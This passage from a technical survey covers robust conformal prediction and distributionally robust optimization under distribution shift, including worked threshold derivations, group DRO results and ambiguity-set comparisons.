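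They tested it on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. A generator produced the faces from attributes such as baldness and lipstick, so they could shift the attributes and measure the true accuracy after each shift. They allowed 31 parameters to change, with the length of the vector δ at most 2. The original accuracy was 91.2%. Over 100 runs, the approximation found shifts that lowered it to 87.4% on average, while a search using reweighted losses lowered it only to 88.9% and took about 200 times as long. In one typical shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%.

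The reweighting search also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it found, predicting 82.1% when the actual accuracy was 88.9%. A search for low accuracy among noisy estimates tends to pick estimates that are too low. Finding a shift with the quadratic approximation and evaluating it with reweighting gave the most reliable results.

For larger shifts, with length up to 10, the approximation predicted 46.6% accuracy, but the true accuracy was 64.8%. It also missed worse shifts that the reweighting search found, where the true accuracy was 59.6%.

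### Shifts that move the inputs

All these methods reweight existing examples. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie, 2026) instead changes the inputs of a fixed model, subject to a limit on the average squared change. The inputs are tables of numbers, such as electricity demand by region and hour. To keep the changes realistic, the paper allows only combinations of a few patterns across regions and a few across hours, using the same patterns for every example.

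Their algorithm returns an interval that contains the worst average loss under such changes. The lower end is the average loss under a permitted change that the algorithm found. For the upper end, it adds a correction that removes local maxima where a search might get stuck. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues doesn't protect against these maxima. The interval is valid even if the search stops early, although it may be wide.

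The method needs a smooth loss with a known limit on its curvature. A change outside the chosen patterns could also raise the average loss more than any change within them, and Zhu and colleagues bound how much the restriction to those patterns leaves out.

### The smallest shift that changes a conclusion

An analyst who has no good basis for choosing p or a limit on δ can ask how large a shift it would take to overturn a conclusion. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a statistic that is currently positive or negative, they find the closest distribution Q under which it is zero, and define

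s = exp( −D_KL(Q‖P) )

A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and a value near 0 means that it takes a very large one. If the statistic is the mean of a variable T, the search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number u:

s = min over u of E_P[ exp(uT) ]

To apply this to a model's loss, let T be the loss minus the highest acceptable loss. For model A and a limit of 3, T is −2 for 90% of houses and 3 for the other 10%. The mean of T reaches zero when the large errors make up 40% of cases, which gives an s-value of 0.73. Model C's errors never exceed 2.1, so no reweighting can raise its mean error to 3, and its s-value is zero.

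Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but add that the threshold should depend on the shift one expects. For example, Model A's value of 0.73 counts as unstable, even though the large errors would have to become four times as common to push the mean error to the limit.

They also define versions in which only chosen variables shift, which helps identify the source of a problem. One of their examples is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all give a regression slope of 0.5 with the same p-value. In the first, s is 0.465 for general shifts but zero if only the distribution of x can change, so only a change in how y depends on x would bring the slope to zero. In the second, s is 0.63 in both cases, because changing the distribution of x is enough.

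### Choosing between a loss bound and a prediction set

A loss bound is a single number for the whole model, so it can help a hospital choose between two models or a regulator decide whether to approve one. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use. Their model was more accurate than qSOFA even on its own worst subsamples, which is a reason to prefer it under many testing policies. But a doctor could not use this comparison to determine which individual diagnoses to doubt.

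Conformal risk control combines the two by adjusting a setting of the prediction rule, such as the threshold for a prediction set, until the expected loss is below a target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends it to distribution shift by reweighting the calibration examples. The guarantee applies to one specified shift, not a whole family of shifts, and large weights may require more calibration data.

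In the simulated hospital of Thams and colleagues, the two outputs behave differently under the same shift. The classifier gives each untested patient a 27% probability of being sick. With the negative log-probability as the score and plenty of calibration data, the ordinary 90% threshold is 1.31. This is exactly the score of an untested sick patient, so every untested patient gets a set containing both diagnoses.

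If the hospital then began testing only healthy patients, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 16%, but coverage would fall only to about 85%. The sets would include the true diagnosis for all the untested patients and for 69% of the tested ones. Coverage stays this high because many of the sets are vague. Even before the shift, more than two-thirds of patients get a set containing both diagnoses. A doctor who sees such a set knows to order a test, while the hospital can tell from the 16% accuracy that it should not rely on the classifier if its testing policy might change that much.

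## What robust training changes in the certificate

Certification guarantees the same coverage whether a model is trained with DRO or ERM, so DRO can improve the certificate only by making the prediction sets smaller. In classification it may not do even that, because Hu and colleagues proved that the two objectives often lead to the same classifier.

### Why worst-case error follows ordinary error

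Their first theorem uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate e. The function g, derived earlier for coverage, gives the lowest probability of any event after a shift. Applied to correct predictions, it makes the worst-case error 1 − g(1−e). For the chi-square divergence this is

worst-case error = e + √(2ρe(1−e))

until it reaches 1, which happens at e = 1/(1+2ρ). Nothing about the classifier enters this formula except e, and the result rises with e. At a radius of 0.01, an error of 10% becomes about 14.2% and an error of 12% becomes about 16.6%. The classifier that is better today is also better in the worst case, so ERM and DRO choose the same one.

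The theorem holds for f-divergence balls around the joint distribution of inputs and labels, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. It also holds when averages over the training sample replace the true ones. At a radius of 4.5, both classifiers in the example have a worst-case error of 100%, so the DRO objective does not distinguish between them. Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that an ERM solution still minimises the worst-case training error in such cases, although other classifiers may tie with it. The result also applies to tuning, so an analyst who picks a training setting by its worst-case 0–1 error picks the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

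Robustness increases the amount of data the learner needs. To keep worst-case error at or below 1% with ρ = 0.01, ordinary error must be at most 0.27%. When some available classifier makes no errors, the number of examples needed to reach ordinary error ε grows as 1/ε. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that for a fixed chi-square radius and small ε, this number grows as 1/ε² when ε is the worst-case error instead.

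Hu and colleagues do not discuss prediction sets, but the same formula applies to the worst-case miss rate of these sets. The worst-case miss rate therefore also ranks models in the same order as the ordinary miss rate, whatever the scores look like. Training that minimised the worst-case miss rate of sets of a fixed size would find the model with the lowest ordinary miss rate.

### Training with a surrogate loss

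Training rarely uses the 0–1 loss, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no indication of how to improve them. Training usually minimises a surrogate instead, such as cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the true label. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if the function that minimises its average, among all possible functions, gives the classifier with the lowest possible error.

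Hu and colleagues show in their second theorem that DRO with such a surrogate also leads to the lowest-error classifier for the original distribution P. The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the learner knows P exactly and can choose any function, f is differentiable, and the loss treats all classes alike (with two classes, it may depend only on the model's output multiplied by the true label, coded as +1 or −1). Every DRO solution then predicts the lowest-error label for almost all inputs that have positive weight under the worst-case distribution, and at least one solution does so for almost all inputs under P.

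We can see why by working out the solution for cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In that case DRO minimises the average of exp(ℓ/γ), where γ is a positive number that depends on the radius. For an input whose labels have true probabilities p_y, the learner picks probabilities u_y to minimise Σ p_y u_y^(−1/γ), and the solution is

u_y proportional to p_y^(γ/(1+γ))

The exponent lies between 0 and 1, so DRO flattens the probabilities without changing their order. For example, when γ = 1, DRO takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This turns 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "fox" into 0.60 and 0.40, so the model still predicts "cat" but with less confidence.

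Flattening the probabilities could change the certificate, because prediction sets depend on them as well as on the top label, but it cannot improve the certificate in this idealised setting. ERM with cross-entropy recovers the true probabilities. Adding a label to a set increases the set's size by one and its coverage by that label's probability. For any required coverage, the sets that are smallest on average therefore contain every label whose true probability exceeds some cut-off. Certification only raises the coverage required under P, so the ERM model's certified sets are already as small as possible on average, at least for inputs drawn from P.

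With two classes, the DRO model's sets are identical, because a label's flattened probability rises whenever its true probability does. With more classes, they can be larger. Suppose one photograph has a label with probability 0.52 and 48 others with 0.01 each, while another has two labels with 0.50 each. Flattening with square roots reduces the 0.52 to about 0.13 and leaves both 0.50s unchanged. The DRO model's sets would then include either of the 0.50 labels long before the 0.52 one, but keeping sets small requires including the more probable label first.

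Real models cannot represent every function, and they learn from finite samples. The third theorem of Hu and colleagues applies under these conditions to models with a single numerical output, including two-class neural networks. If the gradient of the DRO training objective is zero at some parameters, the gradient of the ERM objective with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, is also zero there. This is because the adversary's weights depend only on the size of each loss, so they can be built into the new loss. For convex losses such as the logistic loss, the steeper loss is again classification-calibrated under a mild condition, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence always meets.

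Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still aims at the lowest error under the training distribution but becomes more sensitive to outliers. A mislabelled photograph, for example, has a high loss, so the adversary gives it a large weight. The theorem does not imply that the two trained models are the same, because fitting a limited model to a steeper loss can produce a different classifier. Which model has smaller certified sets then has to be tested empirically.

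### Where the two objectives disagree

The equivalence depends on an adversary who can pick out individual errors. If a shift can only change the mix of named groups, two classifiers with similar overall error can perform very differently under it. Suppose group A makes up 80% of cases and group B 20%, and we compare a classifier whose error is uneven across the groups with one whose error is even, at a chi-square radius of 0.125.

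| | Uneven classifier | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error in group A | 5% | 12% |
| Error in group B | 30% | 12% |
| Ordinary error | 10% | 12% |
| Worst-case error, any reweighting | 25.0% | 28.2% |
| Worst-case error, only the mix changes | 15% | 12% |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) over all reweightings selects the uneven classifier, as empirical risk minimization (ERM) does, while DRO over group mixes selects the even one because the worst mix is 60% group A and 40% group B.

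Limiting the shift to covariates has a similar effect, but only if labels are uncertain given the inputs. For example, if identical loan applicants sometimes repay and sometimes default, the adversary cannot select the defaults without also selecting the repayments. But if each photograph has exactly one possible label, the adversary can still select every error by choosing photographs, so the restriction has no effect and the equivalence holds again.

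The equivalence also fails for continuous losses, as with house-price models A and C, because the average then depends on the size of the errors as well as their frequency. Hu and colleagues confirmed this experimentally when they found that DRO did achieve the lowest worst-case surrogate loss.

Set size matters most here. Certification never reverses a ranking of models by error, but it can reverse a ranking by set size. Suppose one regression model has normally distributed errors. A second has exponentially distributed absolute errors, and its ordinary 90% intervals are 5% narrower than the first's. At ρ = 0.05, certification moves both models to the 96.1% quantile. The second model's intervals are then about 7% wider than the first's, because its large errors are more common.

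When intervals have constant width, the model with the smallest ordinary 96.1% quantile of absolute error has the narrowest certified 90% intervals at ρ = 0.05, so that quantile is the exact training target. Neither ERM nor DRO on the average error minimizes it directly. DRO may come closer because it puts more weight on large errors, but an analyst could also train for the quantile itself, without an adversary.

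### Early evidence on robust training

Much of the case for DRO rests on its treatment of hard examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the worst-case average loss over a chi-square ball as

min over η of { η + √(1+2ρ) · √( E_P[ (ℓ − η)₊² ] ) }

Losses below the best η contribute nothing, so training concentrates on the tail above it. Duchi and Namkoong call the aim uniform performance, meaning fairly low loss on almost all inputs, including those from unlabelled minority groups. In their experiments, DRO lowered losses on difficult subpopulations but made average performance moderately worse. They caution that DRO is not guaranteed to outperform ERM under shifts other than the worst one.

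DRO without groups did less well in the classification experiments of Hu and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured error under the worst change in the frequency of classes, or of subcategories within classes. In all twelve comparisons, DRO with an unrestricted adversary had a higher ordinary error than ERM, and it never had the lowest worst-case error. DRO with an adversary limited to the relevant groups had the lowest worst-case error in eleven comparisons and nearly matched ERM in the other. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, this method cut worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

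These comparisons somewhat favour the group method, because Hu and colleagues evaluated it on the same family of shifts and at the same radius used in its training. They still show that an analyst can use knowledge of which groups may change in frequency, and that a larger family of shifts can make training worse.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to neural networks. Group DRO allows any mixture of named groups, so the worst-case loss is the highest average loss in any one group. Each group combines a label with an attribute that is correlated with the label but does not determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore do well on average by using the background.

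At first, group DRO hardly helped on two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, and once all training losses are near zero, the group DRO and ERM objectives are both near their minimum. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network had to recognise blond hair, group DRO reached 100% training accuracy in every group but only 41.1% test accuracy in the worst one, the same as ERM. The worst-case training loss was therefore useless as a certificate of test performance.

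The gains appeared when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large parameters much more strongly than usual, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. The table compares ERM under standard training with group DRO under early stopping. In MultiNLI, a language dataset, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

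| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's advantage on the image datasets would be even larger if both methods used early stopping, but partly because early stopping harms ERM there, reducing its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%. Even on the stricter comparison, group DRO's gains of 12 to 47 points in worst-group accuracy are large relative to its drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy.

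### Large pretrained models

Group DRO needs group labels for every training and validation example, which many datasets lack (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, estimate the groups instead. They start from TabPFN-3, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Given some labelled rows, it predicts the label of a new row by computing how much attention to give each of them. Kim and colleagues cluster the network's internal representations of the rows within each class, treat the clusters as groups and apply group DRO.

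They retrain only the small component that adjusts this attention, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In a simulation where two minority groups each made up 5% of the labelled rows, the share of a typical minority case's attention that went to rows from its own group rose from 23% before adaptation to 56% after.

In their most informative experiment, they trained the same parts of the model with both objectives on five datasets. DRO had higher worst-group accuracy for each of the five choices of what to retrain, by 20.5 to 25.2 points. When they retrained only the attention component, ERM reached 47.3% and DRO reached 72.6%. Only the objective differed, so the gain came from DRO, not the pretrained model.

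The results on census data from three US states were more mixed. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% when the training and test data came from the same state, and from 64.2% to 68.3% when they came from different ones. The average hides some losses:

| Training state and test state | Original model | After group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Michigan, Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
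| Massachusetts, Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Arizona, Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Michigan, Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| Massachusetts, Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |

Both losses occurred with training data from Massachusetts, where the original model already performed more evenly across groups. DRO helped only where the worst group was far behind. A second version of the method, with a different ambiguity set, also lost accuracy in both Massachusetts cases, but less.

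Each test group in this study combines an attribute with a label, so a model can improve on its worst group partly by predicting the rarer label more often. A user may want this, but simpler methods than DRO can also do it. Kim and colleagues report that mean accuracy over the groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3% on the five datasets, but this mean counts every group equally, so it does not measure accuracy on the original mix of groups.

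Other recent work supports the distinction between kinds of adversary. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on the Adult data with a shift in education. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO without groups and 56% for group DRO, rising to 61% when group DRO also allowed for uncertainty about the distribution within each group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to language models that learn to solve problems, grouping prompts by difficulty.

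### Certifying a robustly trained model

An analyst can certify a DRO-trained model like any other, as long as the calibration data are not used to choose the training radius, the groups or when to stop training. The training radius can differ from the certificate radius. A poor training radius makes the prediction sets larger, but a certificate radius that is too small can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

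The studies above measure accuracy or error, not the size of certified sets, but worst-group accuracy limits how small those sets can be. Suppose the family of shifts contains every mixture of the named groups. The threshold must then reach 90% coverage in each group, so it equals the largest of the groups' 90% score quantiles. When the score is the negative log-probability, a set that contains the true label of a misclassified example must also contain the wrong label the model ranked first. The share of a group's sets with two or more labels is therefore at least 90% minus the model's accuracy in that group.

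For the worst group in CelebA, this minimum is 48.9% with ERM and 1.7% with group DRO. It falls from 30% to 4% for Waterbirds and from 24.3% to 12.3% for MultiNLI. These are lower bounds, so they do not prove that the DRO model's sets are smaller. But they show that the ERM model on CelebA must return both hair colours for nearly half of its worst group, while the DRO model might rarely need to.

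DRO helps much less when the certificate covers an f-divergence ball around all the data. The certificate then depends on a high quantile of the scores over the whole population, and improving the scores of a group that makes up 1% of cases moves that quantile only slightly. If DRO also raises the scores of the other 99%, the certified sets can grow. An analyst should therefore train against the same family of shifts that the certificate covers, and compare certified set sizes on data kept separate from the final calibration set.

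Training can also target the prediction sets directly. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) adds a penalty based on Wasserstein distance to keep coverage close to its target after a shift. In its experiments, worst-case conformal prediction, the approach of Cauchois and colleagues, maintained coverage but produced large sets. The penalised method produced smaller sets and reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage. However, the penalty increased prediction errors, and ordinary conformal prediction always produced even smaller sets. The penalised method's smaller sets come with only a reduced coverage gap in experiments, which is a weaker assurance than the worst-case method's guarantee for every distribution in a ball.

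### Conformal-DRO

All the combinations so far train a model first and calibrate it afterwards. *Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reverses the order by using calibration to build an ambiguity set, then choosing a decision that minimises the worst expected cost over that set.

Two patients with identical records may still respond differently to a drug because of unmeasured biology. Zhang and Zhu therefore give each patient an individual outcome distribution, which they call a latent law. A hospital observes only one outcome from each law, so it cannot estimate any individual law. With more data, it could estimate the average over patients with the same record, but not the law of the next patient.

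Conformal prediction nevertheless gives some information about that law. A conformal set with a miss rate of γ fails to contain the next patient's outcome with probability at most γ. This probability is the average, over patients, of the probability that each patient's own law places outside the set. By Markov's inequality, the next patient's law places more than γ/α outside the set with probability at most α. The ambiguity set contains every law that places at most γ/α outside the conformal set.

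For example, take a 95% conformal set (γ = 0.05) and α = 0.2. With a probability of at least 80%, the next patient's outcome distribution puts at most γ/α = 25% of its weight outside the set. If a treatment's loss is at most 10 for outcomes inside the set and at most 50 for outcomes outside it, its expected loss in that case is at most 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. The hospital calculates this bound for each treatment and chooses the treatment with the lowest bound.

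Zhang and Zhu refine the bound by using several nested conformal sets, which divide the outcomes into shells. The adversary's penalty is higher for putting weight on the outer shells. Finding the worst law is then a small linear program, which always has a solution with weight on at most two shells. The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, the expected loss of the chosen decision under the next law is at most the calculated bound. The analyst must fix the weights on the sets without using the final calibration data. If the loss is unbounded in the outermost shell, the bound may be infinite.

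The test used a simulated shop that orders two products before demand is known. The target was 80%. Both rival methods were given the exact average distribution. One minimised expected cost under it, and the other used a Wasserstein ball around it. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best decision.

| Method | Average regret | Ambiguity set contained the true law | Expected cost within the stated bound |
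|---|---|---|---|
| Average law only | 0.848 | not applicable | 80.4% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.853 | 34.5% | 84.9% |
| Conformal-DRO, one set | 1.616 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Conformal-DRO, eight sets | 1.319 | 94.5% | 100% |

Conformal-DRO comfortably exceeded its target, as expected, because it relies on Markov's inequality, which is usually loose. Using eight sets instead of one reduced regret by 18%. The rival methods also kept costs within their stated bounds at least 80% of the time, with about a third less regret. But Conformal-DRO guarantees this rate without knowing the average law, whereas its rivals reached it in this simulation without a guarantee.

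Conformal-DRO assumes that past and future patients are exchangeable, so the mix of latent laws stays the same. Despite its name, it therefore does not protect against distribution shift in the sense used by Cauchois and colleagues. Zhang and Zhu do not extend it to shifts, but their proof seems to allow an extension, because it uses only the miss rate of each conformal set. If the hospital raised each set's threshold with g⁻¹, those miss rates would hold for every future population within the chosen radius, and so would the bound on expected cost. The larger sets would raise this bound, which is already conservative.

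## Which shifts the guarantee covers

A robust threshold guarantees coverage only for the distributions in its ambiguity set, and different kinds of set contain very different shifts. An f-divergence ball, such as the chi-square ball, contains only reweightings of outcomes that were already possible. For a wildlife camera, it excludes shifts that introduce an animal the camera has never recorded, however rarely that animal appears, and shifts caused by a scratched lens that slightly changes every photograph. Other ambiguity sets cover these changes, but they can be a poor choice when only the mix of familiar cases changes.

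### New outcomes and total variation

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. A chi-square ball around P with a finite radius contains only such distributions, because the divergence is infinite if an event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

Total variation is also an f-divergence, but it stays finite when a shift introduces new outcomes. Moving 2% of the probability to a new outcome gives a total variation distance of 0.02, with 0.01 from the new outcome and 0.01 from the outcomes that lose probability. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* distinguishes the standard total variation ball, which allows new outcomes, from a restricted ball that excludes them.

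For total variation, the radius ρ is the largest fraction of cases that can change, and those cases can change into anything. Coverage at a fixed threshold therefore falls by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) keeps the threshold unchanged and guarantees coverage of 1−α−ρ. Raising the quantile level by ρ, as described earlier, keeps the original target of 1−α. The higher threshold covers enough of the unchanged cases to make up for the changed ones, even if it covers none of them, which is the only option if the new animal is not among the model's labels.

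Neither the chi-square nor the total variation ball is better for every shift. If photographs of a new animal make up 0.1% of future data, the total variation distance is only 0.001, but the chi-square divergence is infinite. The earlier change from an 80/20 to a 60/40 mix of groups A and B has a total variation distance of 0.2. No finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage over a total variation ball of that size, but the 97.6% quantile does so over the smallest chi-square ball that contains this change.

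### Small changes to every case

A scratched lens changes every photograph, so the total variation distance between the new photographs and the old ones can be 1, the maximum. Wasserstein-∞ distance suits this shift better. It is the smallest ε for which we can turn P into Q without moving any case by more than ε, whereas the Wasserstein distance used earlier averages the movements.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. For a given ε, it defines the distance between P and Q as the smallest fraction of cases that must move by more than ε to turn P into Q. The ambiguity set contains every Q for which this fraction is at most ρ.

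Every distribution in the set can provably arise in two steps. Each case first moves by at most ε, and then up to a fraction ρ of cases change into anything. The changes can depend on the cases, so an adversary can pick the most damaging changes. Setting ε = 0 gives a total variation ball, and setting ρ = 0 gives a Wasserstein-∞ ball.

| Ambiguity set for the scores | What can change | Robust threshold |
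|---|---|---|
| f-divergence, radius ρ | How common existing scores are | Quantile at level g⁻¹(1−α) |
| Total variation, radius ρ | A fraction ρ of scores, by any amount | Quantile at level 1−α+ρ |
| Wasserstein-∞, radius ε | Every score, by at most ε | Quantile at level 1−α, plus ε |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, ε and ρ | Every score by at most ε, and a fraction ρ by any amount | Quantile at level 1−α+ρ, plus ε |

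### Deriving the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold

Let F(t) be the share of scores at or below t under P. If a score starts at or below t−ε and rises by at most ε, it ends at or below t. Among the cases that start there, only those that move further can end above t, and they make up at most a fraction ρ of all cases. Coverage after the shift is therefore at least

F(t−ε) − ρ

This is at least 1−α when F(t−ε) is at least 1−α+ρ. The smallest such t is

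worst-case quantile = (quantile of P at level 1−α+ρ) + ε

No threshold below the formula's value works for every distribution in the set. A shift can raise all scores by ε and then move a fraction ρ of the cases from below the threshold to above it. Aolaritei and colleagues construct a sequence of such shifts under which the (1−α)-quantile of the scores approaches the formula's value.

Suppose the score is −log p(y|x) and the probability the model gives to the true label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without a shift, 90% coverage requires including every label with a probability of at least 10%, so the threshold is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Now suppose that every score can rise by up to 0.1 and that 2% of cases can change arbitrarily. Keeping 90% coverage then requires the 92% quantile, −ln 0.08 = 2.53, plus 0.1, which gives a threshold of 2.63. The sets now include every label with a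 probability of at least 7.2%.

The worst shift first raises every score by 0.1, which leaves 92% of scores at or below 2.63. It then moves another 2% of scores above 2.63, leaving 90%. The same kind of shift would reduce the ordinary threshold's coverage to 86.9%.

The next table keeps ε at 0.1 and changes ρ.

| ρ | Threshold | Lowest label probability included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 9.0% |
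| 2% | 2.63 | 7.2% |
| 5% | 3.10 | 4.5% |
| 9% | 4.71 | 0.9% |
| 10% or more | Infinite | Every label included |

The threshold becomes trivial at ρ = α for any model. If ρ is greater than α, a shift can push more than a fraction α of cases above any finite threshold, so 1−α coverage is impossible. If ρ equals α, the threshold must cover every case that can occur under P, and no finite sample can show how large those scores get. (Aolaritei and colleagues give the largest score possible under P as the worst-case quantile for all ρ ≥ α. That is too low when ρ exceeds α, and their own example has quantiles that grow without limit.)

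With n calibration scores, the analyst takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n+1)(1−α+ρ) rounded up, and adds ε to it. In the example, with 1,000 scores, the analyst takes the 921st smallest score. The published correction uses the 922nd, one place higher than the proof requires.

### Coverage for one calibration set

Long and colleagues give a calibration-conditional version of this rule. For ρ < α and a confidence of 1−β, their threshold is

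(quantile of the calibration scores at level 1−α+ρ+√(ln(1/β)/(2n))) + ε

The square root is the same Hoeffding correction for sampling error used when there is no shift. With probability at least 1−β, the quantile therefore covers at least 1−α+ρ of cases under P and so, by the argument above, at least 1−α under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

In the example with 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.039 and the analyst uses the 960th score. A finite threshold requires at least 259 calibration scores, compared with 170 when ρ = 0. The same proof works with the less conservative exact binomial method, which uses the 935th score and needs at least 36 scores for a finite threshold.

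Long and colleagues also give a DRO version that leaves the level at 1−α+ρ and allows for sampling error by adding a second fixed amount to the threshold. It needs the same assumption about the score density as their DRO method for the case without a shift.

### Converting a change in the data into a change in the score

In the formula, ε is in units of the score, but analysts are more likely to know how much the inputs can change, for example from the accuracy of a measuring device. A Lipschitz condition connects the two. A score is k-Lipschitz if changing an example by a distance d never changes its score by more than k·d. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if the data distribution stays within a Lévy–Prokhorov set with parameters ε and ρ, the distribution of such a score stays within one with parameters kε and ρ. The parameter ρ doesn't change because it is the fraction of cases that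 could already have any score.

Suppose a model adds $3,000 to a house's predicted price for each square metre, and new surveyors' floor area measurements differ from the old ones by up to two square metres. The absolute error can then rise by up to $6,000, so the analyst adds $6,000 to the threshold. For a model that adds $1,000 per square metre, the analyst adds $2,000 for the same change in the data.

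Finding k is much harder for a neural network because the condition must hold for every input, including those unlike any real photograph. Aolaritei and colleagues found that a k estimated from data gave a loose bound, and set k = 2 because it was large enough in their experiments. Their theorem still applies to the resulting set of score distributions, but they have no proof that this set covers every change to the photographs they meant to include. *CalPro* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for protein structures, calls coverage bounds based on Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distance "vacuous for deep networks".

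The paper also states incorrectly that any continuous score on a closed and bounded set of examples is Lipschitz. The square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant k because it becomes infinitely steep at zero. A limit on the score's slope would be enough.

The value of k also depends on the choice of distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 moves the photograph a distance of 0.01 if distance is the largest change in any one number, but about 3.9 if distance is Euclidean.

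### A ball around the data or around the scores

An analyst can avoid the Lipschitz condition by directly limiting how far the distribution of scores can shift. Cauchois and colleagues define their ambiguity set over score distributions, and Rahaman and colleagues also limit the distance between score distributions. The guarantee then covers many shifts that a ball around the data distribution would exclude.

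Photographs can change completely while their scores hardly change. For example, if all the calibration photographs are in colour and all the new ones are black and white, a classifier that relies on shape may give both sets almost the same scores. This makes Aolaritei and colleagues' objection that f-divergences handle only absolutely continuous shifts much weaker for scores than for photographs.

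A large shift in the labels for a given input also need not shift the scores much, as *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) points out. For example, if a model used to price some houses $5,000 too high and now prices them $5,000 too low, the absolute errors are the same.

A tiny Wasserstein-∞ distance between two sets of photographs can also become a large one between their scores, because imperceptible changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it. By the data processing inequality, f-divergences, including total variation, are never larger between the scores than between the photographs.

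However, certifying two models at the same score radius does not certify them against the same changes in the data. A classifier that relies on colour may have much higher scores on the black-and-white photographs, so a radius that covers this change for the shape-based classifier may be too small for the colour-based one. A radius for the data describes the same shifts for both models, but for photographs it may be infinite or impossible to estimate.

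The parameter ε also depends on how the analyst defines the score. Multiplying every score by ten leaves f-divergences and total variation unchanged but makes Wasserstein-∞ distances ten times larger. In the numerical example, adding 0.1 to −log p lowered the probability cut-off from 8% to 7.2%. If the score were 1−p instead, the 92% quantile would be 0.92, and adding 0.1 would raise it to 1.02. Since 1−p cannot exceed 1, every set would contain every label. Long and colleagues encountered this problem with the same score.

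### Separating covariate shift from conditional shift

In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Jiahao Ai and Zhimei Ren separate covariate shift from conditional shift, which the joint ball does not do. An analyst can often observe a change in the inputs, because new inputs arrive before their labels, but cannot tell without labels whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Ai and Ren therefore estimate the covariate shift and apply the worst-case analysis only to the conditional shift.

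Their method requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new population. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The odds that it gives to "new" for an input x are proportional to w(x), the ratio of the new probability of x to the old.
2. Weight each calibration score by w at its input. For each new input, add an infinite score with that input's own weight.
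3. Take the weighted quantile at level g⁻¹(1−α), where the radius ρ limits only the conditional shift.

The weighted scores represent an intermediate population with the new inputs but the old relation between inputs and labels. Ai and Ren assume that, at essentially every input, the f-divergence between the new and old label distributions is at most ρ. The divergence between the joint distributions of the new and intermediate populations is the average of these divergences over the new inputs, so it is also at most ρ. The method of Cauchois and colleagues can therefore be applied with the intermediate population as its starting point. If the inputs have not shifted, all the weights are equal and the two methods are the same.

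To see the gain in set size, suppose model errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The mix of A and B changes from 80/20 to 60/40, and the conditional shift has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01. The divergence of the joint shift is the sum of the covariate divergence and the average conditional divergence, so here it is at most 0.105 + 0.01 = 0.115. The table gives the half-widths of 90% intervals when the analyst knows P and the new mix exactly.

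| Method | Quantile level | Mix used | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 90% | 80/20 | 2.00 |
| Weighting alone | 90% | 60/40 | 2.42 |
| Weighting and a conditional radius of 0.01 | 93.7% | 60/40 | 2.87 |
| Joint radius of 0.115 | 98.6% | 80/20 | 3.64 |

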